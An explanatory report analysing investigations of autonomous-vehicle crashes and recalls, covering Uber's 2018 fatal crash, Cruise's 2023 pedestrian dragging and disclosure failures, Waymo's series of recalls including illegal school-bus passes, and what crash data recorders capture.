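Uber had made the operator's job harder five months before the crash by removing the second employee from each car. A new tablet had made it easier to log the software's mistakes, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise was using two operators per car.

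The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at spotting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. A second person in the car might have noticed Herzberg or the operator's phone.

### What was unusual about the scene

The pedestrian was crossing in the dark and away from a crosswalk, both common circumstances in fatal pedestrian crashes. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted in a concurring statement that nearly 75% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70% happen between intersections. These figures count deaths rather than crossings, so they can't be used to estimate how many such pedestrians a test car would meet.

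Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they "routinely" met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although the NTSB writes "occasionally" elsewhere in its report. Their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road like jaywalkers. But the software could assign the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near a crosswalk.

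The median may have encouraged pedestrians to cross there. Its brick paving looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later replaced the paving with rocks.

The person pushing a bicycle is the part of the scene most likely to have been rare. She moved at walking pace but had wheels beside her, so a classifier could plausibly confuse "pedestrian" with "bicyclist". It is much less clear why it would label her a "vehicle". The darkness may have contributed, because the camera could show her only shortly before the impact. But the lidar, which needs no outside light, detected her more than 5 seconds before it.

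The rest of the failure came from the rules Uber's engineers had written about past positions and assumed goals. Those rules would have applied in daylight too.

### Was it a data problem?

If the classifier had consistently labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, the software would have kept her tracking history and could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, even without assigning her crossing as a goal. More training examples of people pushing bicycles, recorded from the side and at night, might have made the label consistent. The NTSB did not publish how many such examples Uber had, so a gap in the training data is plausible but unproven.

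The board gave a different reason why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It wrote that she was away from a crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is hard to reconcile with the board's own description of the design, in which the software could label people as pedestrians anywhere but did not assign them the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk. The crosswalk assumption explains the software's wrong predictions better than its wrong labels.

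The argument against blaming the data is that the software could have avoided the crash with the same poor labels. If it had saved the object's past positions while still switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", it would have had a record of something crossing the road at walking pace, starting more than 5 seconds before impact.

Either a better classifier or a better memory might have saved Herzberg, so both were partly to blame. The memory was the more serious weakness, because every classifier will sometimes waver over an unfamiliar object. Keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changes would help with a loose horse or someone pushing a wheelbarrow, whereas training on more pictures of people with bicycles would help only with that case.

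Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and to allow a pedestrian to be assigned the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

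This is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers had six months to study the crash beforehand. The new version also contained other changes, so the result cannot show how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from the new prediction rules.

### Probable cause and safety culture

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

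The board did not include the software's errors in its statement of probable cause. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and held Uber responsible for not having enough protection against them. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk that the software would fail to classify a pedestrian crossing midblock and predict her path.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people and had a technical team working on system safety, but it had no separate operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It banned phone use at the wheel and caught 18 operators breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. But supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

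After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, another company could still test there with one operator and without submitting a safety application, as Uber had done.

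## The 2023 Cruise crash: a pedestrian under the car

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she was seriously injured but survived. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had run driverless rides in the city since 2021. The robotaxi was a Level 4 car, and nobody was on board to see or hear what had happened.

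Cruise commissioned two investigations. The engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in January 2024, with much of Exponent's blacked out. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Smith points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that Cruise even concealed how many cameras the car had. Exponent's report still gives very precise timings, and some of them weaken Cruise's own account of the crash.

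### From the green light to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street in the right-hand of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection. On the far side, the woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

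Times in the table are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) estimated the speeds at 7.9 and 5.3 seconds before impact from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
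| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | Car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | Not given |
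| 8.8 | Car stops for good | 0 |

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's perception software was working well. It had detected her 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, correctly labelled her a pedestrian, and tracked both her and the Nissan. The paths it predicted for the two at 4.8 seconds before impact were consistent with a collision between them. But Exponent found that the planning software checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, not whether the Nissan might hit her.

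Exponent said one contributing factor was the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might end up in the car's lane. It nevertheless concluded that the car's collision with her "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. It thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In a blog post about the findings, Cruise dropped the "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

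This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation of stopping distance. Exponent found that the car would have stopped short of her if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so software that responded to the first collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to decide, which is a long time for a computer.

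A human driver would have had less margin. Exponent gives a typical reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, so only drivers near the fast end of that range would have braked in time. With the 1.5-second reaction assumed for Williston, a driver would have stopped about 25 feet short of her. Exponent seems to have reached its more pessimistic conclusion by adding 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to the reaction time and comparing the total with the 2.9 seconds available. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so this comparison overstates how hard the collision was to avoid. Exponent also argues, more soundly, that some drivers would not have noticed the Nissan hit her, because of glare or the windshield pillar, and that others would not have expected her to land in their lane.

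Software that waited until the pedestrian landed in the lane had almost no chance of stopping the car in time. She landed 0.78 seconds before impact, which was the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. Koopman is right that the car could physically have stopped, but only if the software had reacted instantly. It took 0.53 seconds to command braking. If it had taken 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at roughly 10 mph instead of 18.6. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", although it had slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

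### Koopman's case for slowing earlier

Koopman also criticises how the car drove before anyone was hurt. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car sped up by about 8 mph because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. It kept accelerating after she left the lane. Koopman points out that if she had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back towards the sidewalk, into the Cruise car's path. A driver could have slowed for that reason without foreseeing that the Nissan would hit her.

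To test a mild version of his argument, suppose the car stops accelerating when she leaves its lane and holds 13.5 mph. It would then have been about 43 feet from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 21.5 feet. Under the Williston assumptions, even a human driver who reacted only when she landed would have stopped in about 37 feet. The Cruise software, with its half-second delay, would have stopped well short of the point of impact.

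Slowing down would have worked, but it is less clear whether a careful driver would have slowed down. The light was green, the limit was 25 mph, and the software correctly predicted that she would clear the lane. California law says that a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman thinks the car may have broken this rule, although the second option makes that debatable. His case is strongest from 4.7 seconds before impact, when she was standing in a live traffic lane with nowhere to go. A driver who saw her there would have had good reason to slow down, and the software had the same information.

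According to the blogger Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, two Cruise employees discussed a meeting in which state officials had asked about braking in anticipation of such a collision, and dismissed the question as an "insane hypothetical". A former industry executive told Luu that most or perhaps all automated vehicles lacked the "scene understanding" to react to a collision in the next lane. If so, other companies' vehicles had the same limitation. Fixing it could cause more false braking, because predicted paths on a busy street often cross briefly.

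### Why the car started moving again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping in place and pulling over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the collision seemed. Hitting a person with the front of the car should have triggered an emergency stop. Exponent traced the pull-over to errors about the pedestrian's position and about the road.

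The software began to lose track of her about a second after the Nissan hit her, as she tumbled over its hood and roof. For the next two seconds it detected her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The Cruise car eventually braked because the software detected something unidentified in the road ahead.

Losing the label did not affect what happened next, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything it had not identified as a vehicle as if it were a person. In the Uber crash, by contrast, each change of label erased the pedestrian's tracking history. Cruise's software also needed to know where the pedestrian was, but she was lying face down, so close to the front of the car that most of her body was hidden from the lidar sensors used to locate her. They could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out towards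 the next lane.

The collision-detection software worked out the point of contact from its most recent tracking data, which wrongly placed the pedestrian at the side of the car. It therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal impact, and chose a manoeuvre called an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

This should still have kept the car in place, because it was already in the outermost traffic lane, with only a bike lane to its right. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the car's map, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. After being stationary for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove on to find one.

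Correcting either the system's estimate of the impact location or its map would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that the system should have been able to tolerate this one. The same applies to errors about the impact location, since a car's sensors often have a poor view of anything touching its bodywork.

### Evidence that she was under the car

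Other readings were inconsistent with a minor side impact. The left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after contact and triggered the anti-lock brakes. The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them.

As the car pulled over, her body resisted its movement. The traction control system activated 3.8 seconds after impact. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software registered a malfunction, which Cruise called a degraded state. According to Luu's notes, the software had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. The diagnosis was wrong, but it made the car stop after dragging her 20 feet. The car could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet.

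Each of these signals can have a harmless cause, such as a pothole triggering the anti-lock brakes or a wheel slipping on a wet road. But the car had just struck something the software was treating as a person, and a moment earlier it had lost track of a real pedestrian in the same place. Together, these facts made a person under the car a likely explanation, but the software had no step that combined them. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

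### A planning failure in a rare situation

Perception errors triggered the pull-over, but letting the car drive away was a planning failure. The designers had allowed the car to move after a possible collision with a person based on a single estimate of where the contact occurred. The car's sensors had an especially poor view of the pedestrian when the software made that estimate. A more cautious plan would have kept the car still despite the errors about her position and the map.

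Pulling over makes sense after two cars scrape each other in traffic. Engineers call the goal a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the remaining risk is not necessarily minimal. He suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. That is a reasonable guess, but the reports do not establish it.

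Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the crash an "edge case" and an "extremely rare event" the next day, when the company decided to keep its cars on the road. Cruise later estimated that its collision-detection software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is about 5% to 40%, so Cruise could not have relied on driving to find the problem.

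By the same estimate, Cruise would have had to expect a repeat with a large fleet. The recall covered 950 driverless systems. If that many cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about three and a half months and 100 million in about three years.

### Would a rule against moving have been enough?

One possible remedy is a rule that the car must stay put after hitting anything that is not clearly a vehicle, until a human has checked. Under that rule, the car would not have dragged the pedestrian. A rule that applied only after striking a person would have been unreliable here, because the software had stopped recognising her as a person just before the impact. The software did not need training examples of people lying under cars to follow the broader rule, because it had detected the collision and was already treating the object as a possible person.

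Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car's video and sound within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them said that the pedestrian had been flung onto the hood and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not verify this account. If it is accurate, waiting a few seconds would have given a remote assistant enough evidence to keep the car still. But the remote team initially described the crash as a minor collision, so human checks can also fail.

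Waiting would delay traffic modestly. Suppose a fleet hits 1,000 traffic cones, bags and other harmless objects for every person it runs over. If each stop for a harmless object blocks a lane for one minute while a remote assistant looks at the video, the total is about 17 hours of blocked lanes, spread across many streets. The rule would need exceptions, such as for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

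A later incident shows where such a rule could fail. On May 8, 2025, also in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider again, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Carscoops reported that Zoox found its software might not detect people lying in certain positions right next to the car. The company recalled 270 vehicles and updated the software to track nearby pedestrians better and keep the car still when someone is close, according to Carrier Management (2025).

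That remedy still depends on detecting the person. A rule triggered by physical contact avoids this problem only if the car detects the contact, which may be harder when a scooter bumps into it at low speed. Such a rule also doesn't protect someone who falls or crawls under a parked car without hitting it.

With this rule, engineers still need data, but of a different kind. They can test whether the car detects contact on every side and at every speed, and whether its sensors cover the ground beside it, instead of teaching a classifier every way a body can lie under a car. They can do much of this testing on a track with dummies, without driving millions of miles to encounter a real case.

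### The recall

Cruise's recall report, submitted on November 2, 2023, described a defect that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) states that the extra movement could injure someone or cause another crash. The remedy was a software update to the collision-detection system. Cruise said a car with the update would have remained stationary on October 2, but its recall report included no test results to support this.

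The recall addressed only what the car did after hitting someone. It did not require the software to anticipate collisions between other road users or to slow down near a pedestrian stranded in the next lane.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. That day Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed its driverless cars. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems had probably kept officials in all three meetings from seeing the video fully or clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The video played properly in a later meeting with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman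 underneath.

NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car hit her. Cruise's leaders were intent on correcting early news stories that had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, and they did not update their public statement after they learned that the car had dragged her.

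Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. It relied largely on interviews with Cruise staff and company documents, and did not interview the regulatory officials. Smith is harsher about what Cruise told the public. He argues that the company misled people and that this became intentional at some point, because Cruise knew its first statement was incomplete and chose not to correct it. He also objects to reducing the crash to a story about a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, since that leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

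The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere two days later. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, ordered the company to show why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete and misleading information, and Cruise offered a settlement in January. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened inquiries. Vogt resigned, other senior staff left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman thinks the mishandled disclosure did more than the crash to force the shutdown.

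Cruise later left the robotaxi business, NBC Miami reported. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the case on January 14, 2025, counts 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. In closing the case, the agency cited the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, and did not say whether the cars had been cautious enough.

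## Waymo robotaxis, a towed pickup and stopped school buses

On December 11, 2023, ten weeks after the Cruise crash, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was towing the pickup backwards and at an angle, which most drivers never see. Less than two years later, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses, which pick up children on ordinary streets every school day.

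Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the Phoenix scene. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup behind it stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup in the same way. Neither car was carrying riders, the difference in speed was small, and nobody was hurt.

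The pickup was towed facing backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the rear. They were turned to one side and kept pulling the pickup sideways, so it stayed at an angle instead of settling in line behind the tow truck.

### Facing one way and moving another

In its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck made its software predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. This is a planning failure, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup. The company has not published the incorrect prediction.

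Wheels roll but do not normally slide sideways, so a vehicle nearly always moves along the line of its body. A simple prediction rule based on this is that a vehicle travelling at speed v, with its body at an angle θ to the road, will move across the road at v sin θ. The rule is about right for a car changing lanes.

Suppose the pickup was moving at 15 mph, or 22 feet per second, with its body at 20 degrees to the road. The rule gives a sideways speed of about 7.5 feet per second, so in two seconds the pickup should move 15 feet sideways, more than the width of a lane. If the pickup pointed out of the Waymo car's lane, the software would predict that it would leave the lane before the car arrived, and would be unlikely to brake. In fact, the tow truck was pulling the pickup straight down the road, with no sideways movement.

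A car changing lanes straightens up after a few seconds, and the software then corrects its prediction. The pickup never straightened up, so software using this rule would keep predicting that it would clear the lane. Other wrong assumptions, such as that the pickup would swing into line like a trailer, could have had the same effect. In either case, the pickup's recorded positions would have contradicted the prediction. Uber's software made a similar mistake when it kept predicting that Elaine Herzberg's bicycle would follow the left lane while she walked across the road.

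### Two cars with the same software

The second collision is unsurprising given the first, because both cars ran the same software and approached the same pickup from the same direction. Two human drivers would have differed in eyesight, habits and caution, so the second might well have steered around it. Most of the 444 recalled vehicles would probably have hit the pickup too.

Shared software also makes software fixes faster. Waymo began installing an update nine days after the collisions and had updated every car by January 12, 2024. In principle, Waymo could have protected the second car within minutes of the first collision by warning the rest of the fleet about the pickup. Waymo mentions no such warning in either of its accounts.

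Waymo calls the chance of meeting such a combination "exceptionally low". By February 2024 its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a driver, and this was the only towed vehicle in the recall. One such encounter in 10 million miles is consistent with a true rate from about once in 2 million miles to once in 400 million. Waymo is probably right that the scene is rare, but a single encounter was too little data to estimate its frequency precisely.

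### A pole, gates and chains

Waymo's next recall involved a common object, the utility pole. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden one while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the software could give a pole a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map lacked a hard road edge to keep the car away from it. Waymo corrected both the software and the map on 672 vehicles. A blog post, *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), reasonably asks how such a score got through peer review, simulation and road testing.

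The third recall, in May 2025, covered collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven, and Waymo reported nine more, none with injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, but does not specify which applied in each collision. It says a November 2024 update made such collisions much less likely.

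### Why the cars drove past school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, crossed in front of it close to children getting off, and drove away around its other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*), but the school district in Austin, Texas, was by then collecting more examples.

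CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that cameras on Austin's buses had recorded 20 illegal passes by December 1. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, and that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since the previous May.

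Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that predicted the intentions of other road users in a new way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that after this release, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive it on to make room.

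Both features are sensible on their own. A robotaxi should get out of the way of a bus that is trying to move, and better predictions should help it do so. The mistake came from combining them, because making room for the bus took priority over the requirement to wait. Waymo changed the priority in an update it installed between November 5 and 17.

### The passes after the update

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after the update. Austin's school district complained on November 20 of five passes since Waymo's November 5 letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. But by late January, Waymo's cars had made at least four more passes since the company said it had fixed the fault, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into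 Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The recall report offers a clue to why, since Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had described, the last on November 14. Austin alone had counted 20 by December 1, so at least eight had another cause, or one Waymo had not yet traced. The cars may have had trouble telling whether a bus's signals were on. In December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for tests in a parking lot. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes the company on collecting data there about "various light patterns and conditions".

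The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving in the mornings and afternoons when school buses were running, but Waymo refused. A pause would have inconvenienced riders, but it was the only measure that did not depend on finding every cause first.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

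### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The best-documented pass happened on January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

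Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless car. Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

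Companies rely on remote staff for scenes their software cannot interpret with confidence. This works only if the software detects its own uncertainty and the person gives a better answer than the software would. The Waymo car stopped and sent the agent the right question, but the agent answered incorrectly and the car accepted the answer.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No." The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the "No" could have applied to either. The video may also have been unclear, or the agent may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. These explanations call for different remedies, such as a clearer question or better video.

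Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so even a small error rate matters. If the cars met 2,000 a week and asked agents for help with one in ten, and the agents wrongly answered "No" to one question in 200, the cars would illegally pass one bus a week.

If an agent wrongly says that the signals are on, the car waits for perhaps a minute, but if the agent wrongly says they are off, the car may drive towards a child crossing the road. So it would make sense for a car that detects what may be a loading school bus to stay put until the bus moves or the arms fold in, whatever one agent says. Asking a second agent would help less than it seems to, because both would be looking at the same video.

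Remote staff do better when they have time to think. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23. An agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo issued two more recalls in the first half of 2026. On April 20, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but did not stop. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. Here too, the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo had no permanent fix ready when it filed the recall in May, so it narrowed the operational design domain to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely.

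The other recall concerned roadworks on freeways. On April 19, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone, as another had done eight days earlier. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to software that either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. As in Phoenix in 2023, cars with the same software made the same mistake one after another.

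Waymo halted freeway driving, updated its software and resumed on June 25. The changes included slowing cars down when they detected a possible construction zone and giving remote staff a larger role. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on US 101 involved no collisions or injuries.

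CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) adds that robotaxis had shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Stopping when the traffic lights go out is safer than carrying on regardless, but a whole fleet stopping can block a city's streets.

### What Waymo's crash rates measure

Waymo calculates that, despite these failures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

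These are the company's own comparisons. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The falling rate supports Waymo's claim to be improving, but the analysis does not compare Waymo with human drivers.

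The Santa Monica crash shows how much such a comparison can depend on the car's speed before braking. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before touching the child, who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that its model predicted an impact at about 14 mph with an attentive human driver. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that approached at just under 16 mph. A driver who saw children and a crossing guard outside a school might already have been going that slowly. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

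Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus when no child is in the way. Two dozen illegal passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they are statistically compatible with a collision risk as high as about 12% per pass. The true risk is probably far lower, but two dozen passes are too few to show that.

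An average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance, one of them beside a school bus. If robotaxis injured 18 over the same distance, ten of them beside school buses, they would cut injuries by 82% overall but be ten times as dangerous around school buses. Nothing suggests that Waymo's record looks like this, and the company reports no collisions in the school-bus incidents, but the overall figure is not enough to rule it out.

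Waymo says it also performs better than human drivers around school buses, and points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Testing the claim requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo's two dozen passes in the first half of a school year amount to about 50 a year, or 0.5% of the human total. Its cars would therefore have been better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of the city's encounters with stopped school buses. Neither Waymo nor the district appears to have published that share.

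## What investigators can learn about a car's training data

After a crash like the one at Fontana, people often suggest that the software had never been trained on that kind of scene. The number of similar scenes in the training data would test this explanation, but none of the investigations described so far appears to have published it.

Investigators can't tell from the car alone how many images of overturned trucks were used to train its network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. The company installs the finished weights in the car and keeps the images. Every image changes many of the weights slightly, so nobody can work out the number of truck images by examining the 50 million weights.

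Investigators can't tell from the number of crashes how often a kind of scene appeared in the training data. Suppose a fleet comes across 1,000 parked fire engines and hits ten, and comes across ten overturned trucks and hits all ten. There were ten crashes with each, but the software handles fire engines far better, possibly because it trained on more of them.

NHTSA came closest to describing a car's training data in its report on the Williston crash. It wrote that the camera chip's training images showed the rears of vehicles, but did not say how many images there were. The description almost certainly came from the companies, because the wrecked car held no information about the training images.

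### What the car records

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and a few other readings from the seconds around a crash. It can show that nobody braked, but not what the software detected. American rules set a format for these recorders but don't require cars to have one. In 2024 NHTSA extended the recording period from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. At 70 mph, the recorder would cover the last 2,050 feet instead of the last 510. The rule doesn't require any data on driver assistance.

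No other federal rule fills this gap for Level 2 systems, as the NTSB pointed out in its report on the two BlueCruise crashes. The government planned a first step towards such a rule but dropped it in 2025. The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022, and they must cover all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave, and which faults occurred. Those records would settle disputes like the one over whether Autopilot was on in the Handan crash. But the board's list of minimum data doesn't include camera images or detected objects, so a car could comply and still leave no evidence of why it missed something.

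Manufacturers' own logs can hold much more. The Tesla at Williston had no event data recorder, but its memory card normally keeps a record for the car's whole life. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables and 42 kinds of error message, covering the 42 hours before the crash. Only Tesla's software could read the data, so investigators could not check it independently. Some variables were recorded only when they changed, so a gap in the log may not be a fault.

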